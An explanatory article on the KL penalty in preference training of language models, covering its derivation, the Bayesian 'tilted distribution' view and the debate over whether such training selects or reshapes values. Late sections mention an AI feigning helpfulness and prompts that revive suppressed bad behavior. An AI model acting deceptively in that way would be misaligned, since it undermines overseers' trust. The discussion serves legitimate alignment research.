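# KL regularization and how far preference training can change a language model

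## The KL penalty and the model it anchors to

KL regularization keeps a language model close to a fixed earlier version of itself while further training changes its behavior. Developers use it mostly in preference training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant by rewarding it for answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. The training objective combines a reward for good answers with a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the earlier version. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

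The KL penalty was first used for a practical reason, to prevent bad output. Some writers draw a larger conclusion: because training is penalized for moving the model away from its pretrained state, preference training may only be able to select among tendencies the model already had, not give it new values. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what the penalty measures and which earlier model it uses as the reference.

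### From text predictor to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through later training stages, gives only the name and the dates in office.

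The usual recipe for those later stages comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model by ordinary next-token prediction on answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts.

Next they built a reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to score each answer so that the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other. Only the differences are meaningful, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit to the comparisons unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

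In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores replaced human labels here. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then training against it. According to Lambert, RLHF is now used alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from tasks with checkable answers.

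The KL penalty enters during reinforcement learning.

### What KL divergence measures

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The second column below shows its probability for each answer, and the third shows the tuned model's.

| Answer | Reference | Tuned | Log of tuned / reference | Tuned probability × log ratio |
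|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainly | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.22 |
| Yes, perhaps | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

The last column adds up to 0.58. This is KL(tuned || reference), the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A single answer can have a negative log ratio, as "Yes, certainly" does, but the average is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match.

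The order of the arguments matters. KL(reference || tuned), which averages over the reference model's samples, comes to 0.50 for the same numbers. Preference training normally uses KL(tuned || reference), which many papers call the reverse KL. This divergence rises little when the tuned model drops an answer and a lot when it adopts a rare one. A tuned model that always said "No" would have a divergence of 2.30 nats, which is ln(1/0.1), while one that always said "Yes, certainly" would have a divergence of only 0.51 nats. If the tuned model gave any probability to an answer that had zero probability under the reference, the divergence would be infinite.

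Real answers run to many tokens, and nobody can list all of them. What makes the penalty computable is that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for the tokens. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, y_t for its t-th token, y_<t for the tokens before that one, π for the tuned model and ρ for the reference. Averaging over answers sampled from π then gives

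KL( π(·|x) || ρ(·|x) ) = E_{y~π} [ Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) || ρ(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

The divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers the tuned model writes. The toy example confirms this if each word counts as one token. On the first word, the reference splits 0.9 to 0.1 between "Yes" and "No", while the tuned model splits evenly, which gives a divergence of 0.51 nats. After "Yes", the two models diverge by 0.15 nats on the second word, but the tuned model writes "Yes" only half the time, so this adds 0.07. After "No", there is no further divergence. The total is again 0.58 nats.

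A KL figure in nats is hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues steered a model to 10 nats per 24-token continuation, or about 0.4 nats per token. The same 10 nats spread over a 500-token answer would be 0.02 nats per token. Reported figures are usually also averages over prompts, so an average of 1 nat could describe a model that moved by 1 nat on every prompt or one that moved by 100 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the rest. This second ambiguity is a problem for arguments about values, because only a few prompts may bear on them.

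### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximizes

E_{x~D, y~π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · E_{x~D} [ KL( π(·|x) || ρ(·|x) ) ]

where D is the collection of prompts and r is the reward model's score. The left-hand term pulls the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, with no regard for whether the text is natural. The right-hand term pulls it back toward the reference. Beta sets the exchange rate between them: how much reward one nat of divergence must earn.

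Give the three answers above scores of 0, 1 and 2. Moving from the reference to the tuned probabilities lifts the average score from 0.5 to 1.3, a gain of 0.8, at a price of 0.58 times beta. With beta at 1 the move pays. With beta at 2 it does not, and the model would do better to stay where it was or to move less. (The exact optimum has a simple form, the reference probability times exp(reward / beta), renormalized.)

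In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set beta at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward to a variance of one over the reference model's samples, so beta was the number of standard deviations by which the reward had to rise to offset the penalty for each nat of divergence. They also found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and adjusted beta during training to hold the model there.

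In practice, the reference model and the model in training each compute the probability of every sampled answer, and the software subtracts beta times the log ratio of the two from the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave the reward once, for the entire summary, while Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty at every token.

### Which model is the reference?

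The reference model in the KL penalty is "typically the supervised fine-tuned model", as Liu and colleagues put it, so the common shorthand of a pull toward the base model is usually inaccurate. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both anchored to a supervised fine-tuned model. In their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used different references for different tasks. For summarization, they anchored to a pretrained GPT-2, changed only by lowering the sampling temperature, which favors likelier tokens. For continuing stories in a given style, they anchored to a GPT-2 that they had first fine-tuned on a collection of books.

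The KL penalty in the InstructGPT recipe limits only how far the model moves from the SFT model, not how far supervised fine-tuning has already moved it from the base model. That earlier change may not be small. Ouyang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 passes over the data because the extra passes improved human ratings, even though their models began to overfit after one. Anyone who uses the penalty to argue that the final model's behavior was already present in the base model must therefore assume that supervised fine-tuning, too, only selects among behaviors the base model already had.

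One result suggests that the choice of reference may not matter much for some purposes. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this by raising beta. Reward fell sharply, and two of the scores never fully recovered. Measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results. Adding a separate term to the objective, which kept training the model on pretraining text, worked better. So a model can stay close to the reference on assistant prompts and still lose some of what pretraining taught it. The test concerned reading comprehension, though, and the result may not apply to values.

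### Where the penalty came from

The idea predates RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. Their prior was a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. It wrote dull melodies and repeated itself constantly. They trained copies of it further with a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, which they did not consider a full account of good music, and used a frozen copy of the original as the prior. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63 percent to almost nothing. A comparison network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes about the same probability as random picks from the 38 available actions.

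Jaques and colleagues wanted the anchor to preserve what the network had learned from data, keep its output varied, and guard against a reward they could not fully trust. The variety comes from the penalty's entropy term. The negative log ratio is the log-probability under the reference model minus the log-probability under the tuned model. Averaged over samples from the tuned model, the second term, including its minus sign, is that model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. When they used only the first term, the optimal policy was deterministic.

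Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models and human judgments. They too wanted the penalty to preserve entropy, and they also wanted it to keep the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. On the style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a model trained for positive sentiment wrote strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Stiennon and colleagues gave the first two reasons again. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues described the penalty in a single clause, as a way to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model, which means raising its score after the answers have stopped improving.

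None of these papers presents the penalty as a way to preserve or limit a model's values. Jaques and colleagues come closest, since they wanted to retain what a network had learned about melodies. The penalty may still have effects its inventors did not intend. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that argues for one reading of this kind, states that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood".

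### The question at issue

Preference training comes after pretraining and, at least in the best-documented early case, used far less computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 percent of the pretraining figure. Yet labelers preferred that model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

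A bug in the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues shows how far a model's behavior can change even with a KL penalty. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model trained toward negative sentiment while the penalty still held it to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to write nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The penalty kept the text fluent but didn't prevent the change in content. However, GPT-2 had learned from web pages and could presumably write such text before fine-tuning, so the episode is as consistent with training selecting an existing behavior as with training changing the model deeply.

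Researchers disagree about whether a short, late stage of training with a KL penalty can reshape what a model values or can only select from what pretraining produced. Some think it can only select, building on *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which treats the tuned model as the original model updated on the reward. Others regard the penalty as an optimization tool and draw no conclusions about values from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lends this view some support by remarking that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. A third group accepts that the divergence stays small but denies that this limits much, because a few nats in the right places can change behavior completely. Still others attribute the anchoring to the model's training on answers it samples from itself, which would keep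 it near its starting point even with beta at zero.

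## The Bayesian view: the tuned model as a reweighted reference model

The exact optimum of the penalized objective is the reference probability times exp(reward / β), renormalized. The claim that preference training can only select among existing tendencies starts from this result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward providing the evidence.

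### Reward without a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley first consider training that maximizes only average reward. If one answer scores higher than all others, the best possible model gives that answer every time, because assigning probability to any other answer lowers the average. They call this distribution collapse. Neither a perfect search over possible answers nor a reward that captured human preferences exactly would prevent it. They concede that for a task like translation one may want only the best output, but argue that a full spread of answers is useful even there because it lets one measure the model's uncertainty.

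Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for text containing a chosen word and 0 for all other text. One such word was "Paris", which the original model used in about 5 texts out of 10,000. A single mention earns the full reward, and many different sentences mention Paris once. Yet the model trained on reward alone produced a narrow range of text that kept repeating "Paris". When the reward came from a classifier for very positive text, the same method produced strings like "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance".

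The "Paris" case doesn't quite fit this explanation, because many texts tie for the highest score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with such a tie, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the original variety among correct answers. Maximizing reward therefore permits collapse here but doesn't require it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective, and holds that the KL penalty counteracts that pressure only if developers tune it carefully.

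### Deriving the tilted distribution

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. As before, π is the tuned model, ρ the reference, r the reward and β the price of a nat of divergence. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so the two sums can merge into one:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence, multiplied by −β, if the terms in square brackets added up to one. They don't, so call their sum Z and divide by it. The result is the tilted distribution:

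π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting it back gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the only way to raise the objective is to lower KL(π || π*). That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum. KL(π || π*) measures how far the tuned model is from this target, while the KL penalty in the objective measures how far it has moved from the reference.

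In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues gave essentially this proof and noted that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimum in 2019 without deriving it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it using calculus, setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives log π(y) = log ρ(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, which is the logarithm of the same formula.

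With β at 1, the three answers from the earlier example work out as follows.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainly | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Yes, perhaps | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| No | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products add up to Z = 2.15, so the highest possible value of the objective is ln 2.15, or 0.77. The tuned model in that example, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, scored 1.3 minus 0.58, or about 0.72. It fell short by 0.05, its divergence from the tilted distribution, because it gave "No" too much probability.

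### Prior, evidence and posterior

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels when Z divides it out. So the rewards can be shifted until the highest is zero. Then exp(r(y)/β) lies between 0 and 1, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat it as a probability: the chance that answer y meets the standard the reward expresses. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer given that the standard is met:

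P(y | met) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / P(met)

This is the tilted distribution. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, and P(met) is the chance that a random answer from the reference model meets the standard. In the three-answer example, the likelihoods are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the reference model meets the standard 29 percent of the time. The Bayesian reading is most literal when the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, because the tilted distribution is then the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

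Nobody can compute this posterior for a language model by listing every possible answer. Variational inference is a standard way around the problem: choose a family of distributions that one can work with, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can produce with some setting of its weights. With β at 1 and the rewards shifted as above, any π satisfies

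log P(met) ≥ E_{y~π} [ r(y) ] − KL(π || ρ)

The right-hand side is the penalized objective, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound. It is smaller than the left-hand side by KL(π || π*). Training with a KL penalty therefore performs variational inference.

The identity holds for any reward with an upper bound, including one that scores answers at random, so calling the tuned model a posterior does not show that the update was warranted. Developers also set the strength of the evidence by hand, through their choice of β, rather than observing it. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, who prefer to view the training as moving the model toward a target distribution, describe β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

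### Choosing a target and reaching it

For Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the main advantage of the Bayesian reading is that it splits fine-tuning into two problems, modeling and inference. Modeling means deciding which distribution the developers want. Inference means producing samples from that distribution, or from something close to it. A bad output can then occur either because the developers specified the wrong target or because training approximated the right one badly.

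Exponentiating a reward is only one way to specify a target distribution. If a chatbot must never curse, the target can be the reference model with every text containing a curse removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This filtered model is the reference model conditioned on its output being acceptable. Some other targets can't be specified by a reward that scores one answer at a time. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half the biographies a model wrote to be about women, a proportion that can't be judged from a single biography. They defined the target distribution directly and trained the model toward it, which raised the share from about 7 percent to about 36 percent. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, therefore treats RLHF as a special case of matching a target distribution.

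Inference does not require training. In rejection sampling, the system draws answers from the unchanged reference model, discarding each unacceptable answer and drawing another. The kept answers follow the filtered model exactly. With a graded reward, the system shifts the rewards so that the highest is zero and keeps each answer with probability exp(r(y)/β). The kept answers then follow the tilted distribution. In the three-answer example, the system would keep about 29 of every 100 draws.

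Training with a KL penalty and filtering the reference model's answers have the same kind of target distribution. Filtering matches it exactly, but requires generating and discarding extra answers every time someone asks a question. Training requires its extra computation only once, but the tuned model may not match the target.

### What the reweighting preserves

For any two answers a and b, dividing one tilted probability by the other removes Z:

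π*(a) / π*(b) = ρ(a) / ρ(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Two answers with equal reward keep their relative odds. If the reference model opens with "Certainly" nine times as often as with "Of course", and the reward is the same either way, the ideal tuned model does too. A reward gap of d multiplies the odds by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7 and a gap of 1 by about 22,000. The same exponential applies to errors in the reward model, so a score that is 0.3 too high makes an answer's odds 20 times too high.

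The tuned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any reward. *SAGE* (2026) infers from this that such training gains stability but limits exploration to what the reference already supports. A standard language model gives every sequence some probability, so the zero case seldom matters in practice, and the effect on very unlikely answers is more important.

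The target can preserve the reference model's odds and still lack variety. If the reference favors one correct solution over another by a thousand to one, the target does too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual settings therefore define highly concentrated targets, so correctly optimizing the penalized objective can reduce diversity. They propose changing the rewards so that the target covers several kinds of good answer.

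### A one-in-ten-thousand behavior

Suppose the reference model shows some behavior with probability 0.0001. Answers that show it earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The behavior's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026, which gives it a weight of 2.203. Everything else keeps its weight of 0.9999. The tuned model therefore shows the behavior with probability 2.203 / 3.203, or about 0.69.

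Because the odds among answers within each group do not change, the whole divergence comes from the shift between the groups:

0.688 × ln(0.688 / 0.0001) + 0.312 × ln(0.312 / 0.9999) = 5.7 nats

Dymetman shows that no model can produce the behavior this often with a smaller KL divergence from the reference. Producing it every time would require a divergence of ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, which is the upper limit for the tilted distribution however small β becomes.

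The result is very sensitive to β.

| β | Tuned probability of the behavior | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 5.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.99998 | 9.2 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 takes a behavior from 1 answer in 70 to most answers. At 0.2 the penalty seems to hold rare behavior back firmly, but at 0.05 it hardly does so at all. Readers therefore can't infer much about the optimum from a report that training used "a KL penalty" unless they also know the size of β relative to the rewards. For all-or-nothing rewards like these, Dymetman suggests choosing a success rate and calculating β from it. A 90 percent success rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and 0.088 if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

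The example also shows why developers train a model instead of using rejection sampling, which would match the target distribution exactly. A system would have to draw about 6,900 answers from the reference for each one it kept.

### Whether trained models reach the target

The optimum above is over all probability distributions, but a neural network can produce only some of them. The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*) still holds for each distribution the network can produce, so the best weights are still those that bring the network closest to the tilted distribution in KL(π || π*). Even then, the network may remain far from the tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say that the posterior may lie outside what a language model can represent.

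Dymetman considers the case where a program marks each answer as valid or invalid and the reward is 1 or 0. As β falls toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to valid answers. Of all the models that never give an invalid answer, the filtered model is the closest to the reference, and it keeps the reference's relative odds among valid answers. In theory, then, a weak penalty leads to the ideal result. But the filtered model cannot replace the tilted distribution as the target in KL(π || π*), because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives invalid answers any probability, as every standard language model does.

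The filtered model is also hard to represent. To sample from it one token at a time, a network would have to weight each possible next token by the chance that the reference, continuing from there, would end up with a valid answer. Always writing one memorized valid answer is far easier. The difference in score between two models the network can produce is the difference in how often they give valid answers, minus β times the difference in their divergence from the reference. When β is small enough, the model that gives valid answers more often scores higher, even if its answers are much less varied. Dymetman argues that if the network can't represent the filtered model, training will tend to end at a model that repeats a few valid answers.

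He demonstrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its last token matches its first. The tuned model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At a β of 0.2, three of the nine valid sequences get 97 percent of the probability, whereas the filtered model would give about 49 percent to the other six. At a β of 0.1, a single sequence gets 97 percent. The same pattern appeared with eight different random reference models.

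It is uncertain how far this carries over to large networks, because the toy model has a severe handicap that modern language models, which see all the preceding tokens, do not share. The handicap also forced a trade-off between coverage and validity, and the limited model that best covered the filtered model's answers was valid only 39 percent of the time. Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction and does not claim to have proved it. But he also saw collapse at small β after removing the handicap so that the model could represent the target exactly. Early in training, the steep gain from becoming valid pushed the model toward a single answer before it got near the target. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β reduced the problem considerably, so the path of training matters as well as the network's capacity.

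An experiment with GPT-2 also suggests that training with a KL penalty can miss the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that penalized training succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, since reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, while the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimizes a divergence but isn't reinforcement learning, works well. But when Khalifa and colleagues tested PPO with a KL penalty and a reward for very positive text, two sentences made up 4,418 and 3,560 of 10,000 samples, one of them "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" If the tuned model had matched the posterior, those two sentences would also make up about 80 percent of the very positive text that GPT-2 produces, which is hard to believe. The test doesn't show whether the network was unable to represent the posterior or training failed to find it.

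Korbak, Perez and Buckley also acknowledge that they cannot explain why average reward rises during RLHF roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference. The tilted distribution produces this curve if reward scores are normally distributed under the reference, in which case the gain in average reward equals the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of twice the divergence. But each point on that curve is the exact optimum for a different value of β, and a model partway through training at one β need not match any of them.

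In the form given in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the identity equates the gap between β log Z and the objective a model achieves with β times the model's divergence from the tilted distribution. Anyone who knew Z could therefore compute how far a tuned model is from the posterior. But Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's samples, and rare samples can dominate it. In the one-in-ten-thousand example, the rare answer supplies 69 percent of Z, and an estimate from 1,000 samples would most likely miss that answer.

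The claim that real tuned models are posteriors is therefore best treated as an approximation, which is better for some values of β than others. With a large β, the target lies close to the reference model, where training starts, and the approximation is plausible. It can fail badly when β is small, and the first sign of failure is that equally rewarded behaviors no longer keep their relative odds from the reference model, as the argument about selection requires. In the cases described here, though, the failure left the models with a narrower range of behavior than the posterior would have, so they are poor examples of training building something new.

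## The case that the penalty caps how far values can change

The claim that preference training selects among existing dispositions rather than building new ones rests on two properties of the tilted distribution, which is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The penalty limits how much a given reward can raise or lower the odds of a behavior, and equally rewarded behaviors keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference model. If trained models come close to this optimum, most of what looks like a model's values must have formed before preference training.

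### The largest possible change in odds

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. A reward gap of d between two answers multiplies the odds between them by exp(d/β), so no reward function can multiply those odds by more than exp(1/β) or by less than exp(−1/β).

The same limits apply to a behavior that many different answers can show, such as flattering the user. Training multiplies the behavior's odds by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers that show it, divided by the average over those that don't. Both averages lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so this ratio stays within the same limits. A behavior can appear in more than half of the tuned model's answers only if its probability under the reference model is above 1 / (1 + exp(1/β)), which is very close to exp(−1/β) when β is small.

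| β | Largest change in odds | Reference probability needed to reach one half | Lowest probability for a behavior that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.0037 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.0067 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

A behavior reaches these extremes only if every answer that shows it scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, or the reverse. With a gap of 0.5 between the scores and a β of 0.1, the odds change by a factor of only 148.

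The cap applies to the whole answer, so it limits some kinds of change much more than others. Suppose a disposition shows up in 20 choices during a long task, and the reference model makes each choice 10 percent of the time, independently of the rest. The full pattern has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At a β of 0.05, the largest possible boost raises that to about 5 × 10⁻¹², which is still too low for the pattern to ever appear in practice. Now suppose the reference model writes as a character who makes all 20 choices in one answer out of a thousand. The same boost makes that character all but certain. Training can therefore easily promote a character that pretraining has already put together, but it can't produce a new combination of habits. This is probably the best argument for the word "select".

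Training may also stop well short of the cap, because it can reinforce only the answers that the model samples. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, call this a sampling trap. They study distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one and tends to lose the larger one's rarer behavior. In a two-dimensional experiment, the true distribution had eight clusters, a broad model covered six, and a distilled model covered three or four. The reward favored a single cluster. In nearly all settings, training the broad model on the reward and then distilling it earned more reward than distilling first, and extra training did not make up for distilling first.

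Cha and Cho found much the same with small language models, but their result is weaker evidence about rare behavior because the larger model was already likely to write the rewarded text, and the two reference models differed in size as well as in breadth. They also argue, correctly, that the penalty on a forgotten behavior grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero, but this growth is only logarithmic. Making a one-in-a-billion behavior certain takes 20.7 nats, which is a penalty of 2.1 units of reward at a β of 0.1 and 0.2 at a β of 0.01.

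### The floor under unwanted behavior

The penalty also limits how rare training can make a behavior. At a β of 0.1, a behavior that the reference model shows 1 percent of the time can fall no lower than a probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. Even at that rate, it would appear about 460 times in a billion such prompts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, start from the same concern, since a chatbot may face billions of queries.

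They sketch a proof that any KL penalty above zero forces a trade-off between avoiding bad outputs and maximizing return, meaning reward minus penalty. If the reference model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the model with the highest possible return. Any model that produces fewer must therefore have a lower return, or it would have been the best.

Removing bad outputs entirely and rescaling the rest lowers the objective only slightly, by about β times p, where p is the probability of bad outputs at the optimum. In the example above, that is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ units of reward, far too small to detect amid the noise of training. By contrast, forcing the one-in-a-billion behavior to certainty at the same β gains at most 1 unit of reward and incurs a penalty of 2.1. The penalty therefore strongly discourages behavior that is new to the model, but barely discourages completely removing behavior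 that was already uncommon.

In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, bad outputs survived training because the model rarely sampled them. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with two tokens, and calculated the exact total probability of completions containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly, then made little further progress because the model now seldom produced the words, so training seldom had a chance to discourage them. Adding a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 or 1 (they write the coefficient as 1/β) made essentially no difference. They saw an effect only when they raised β to 10. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to generate low-reward outputs, then directly lowers the probability of those outputs in the first. Without a KL penalty, it made the swear words far less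 likely than ordinary reinforcement learning did, with almost no loss in average reward.

Rare behavior left after training can matter more than its frequency suggests, because a prompt can bring it back. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a trained model as a mixture with a small weight on a badly behaved component. Prompt text that this component is more likely to write than the rest of the mixture shifts weight toward it. If the component starts with a weight of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, the prompt must supply 14.6 nats of such evidence to reach even odds. The paper reports an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, which had been trained with RLHF, in which a few sentences of disagreeable text in the prompt led the model to produce more disagreeable text. It also raises the possibility that RLHF lowers the bad component's weight while making it easier to distinguish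 from the rest, in which case fewer sentences would be enough to bring it back.

### When the reward cannot separate two dispositions

The cap concerns behavior that the reward scores clearly higher or lower than the alternatives. Often the scores are nearly equal, and then the reference model's odds have much more influence on what the trained model does.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works through a case with two answers. Suppose people prefer the first answer 60 percent of the time, and the reward model has learned this exactly. The reference model gives that answer only 10 percent of the time. At a β of 1, the optimum multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 (60/40), so the tuned model gives the preferred answer only 14 percent of the time. It would match the 60 percent only if the reference model were evenly split. The paper calls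 this a bias of the algorithm and proposes a different objective to remove it. On the Bayesian reading, the result is not an error, because a posterior is supposed to depend on its prior. Whether it counts as a bias depends on whether the reference model's probabilities deserve any weight, which is far from obvious for values.

In the extreme case, two possible characters earn exactly the same reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, gives the standard example. Fine-tuning a model to be helpful could produce one that predicts the words of a very helpful AI, or one that predicts the words of an AI pretending to be helpful. Both score well. If the two characters write the same answers to every training prompt, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. This holds at every value of β, so developers can't change those odds by lowering β.

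The paper also gives an everyday example of how prior knowledge settles such questions. A predictive model given evidence that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area may infer that he went home to his family if it has little information about him. But if its information includes that he grew up in the Bay Area, an earthquake becomes the better guess from the same evidence.

The argument must assume that fine-tuning changes how much weight each existing character gets, much as Bayesian updating would, and does not alter the characters themselves. Otherwise, it cannot conclude that the reference model's odds between honest and feigned helpfulness carry over to new prompts. This is an empirical assumption about how networks generalize, and it does not follow from the mathematics. The training objective covers only answers to training prompts, where the two characters agree. Two networks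 could both match the tilted distribution on those prompts, and so score equally on the objective, yet behave quite differently on other prompts.

### Those who welcome the cap

Hubinger and his co-authors call one version of this claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, RLHF produces a predictive model conditioned on some observation, such as "the following text meets this standard", rather than some other kind of agent. They hope it is true. They think a model that only predicts is easier to make safe than one with its own goals, because prediction is such a simple training objective. They also consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models.

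A model that cannot move far from its pretrained distribution is more likely to remain a predictor, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends a KL penalty partly for this reason. It also recommends rewards with an upper and lower bound, because these limit how large the update can be. This uses the exp(1/β) cap as a safety measure.

They do not think that conditioning is safe by default, because a predictive model asked for a brilliant piece of research might predict what a dangerous AI would write. They are also not sure that the hypothesis is true, and they particularly doubt whether prediction is the best way to understand models after RLHF. If it is true, they point out, people who would rather have something other than a predictor might have no way to build one with current techniques.

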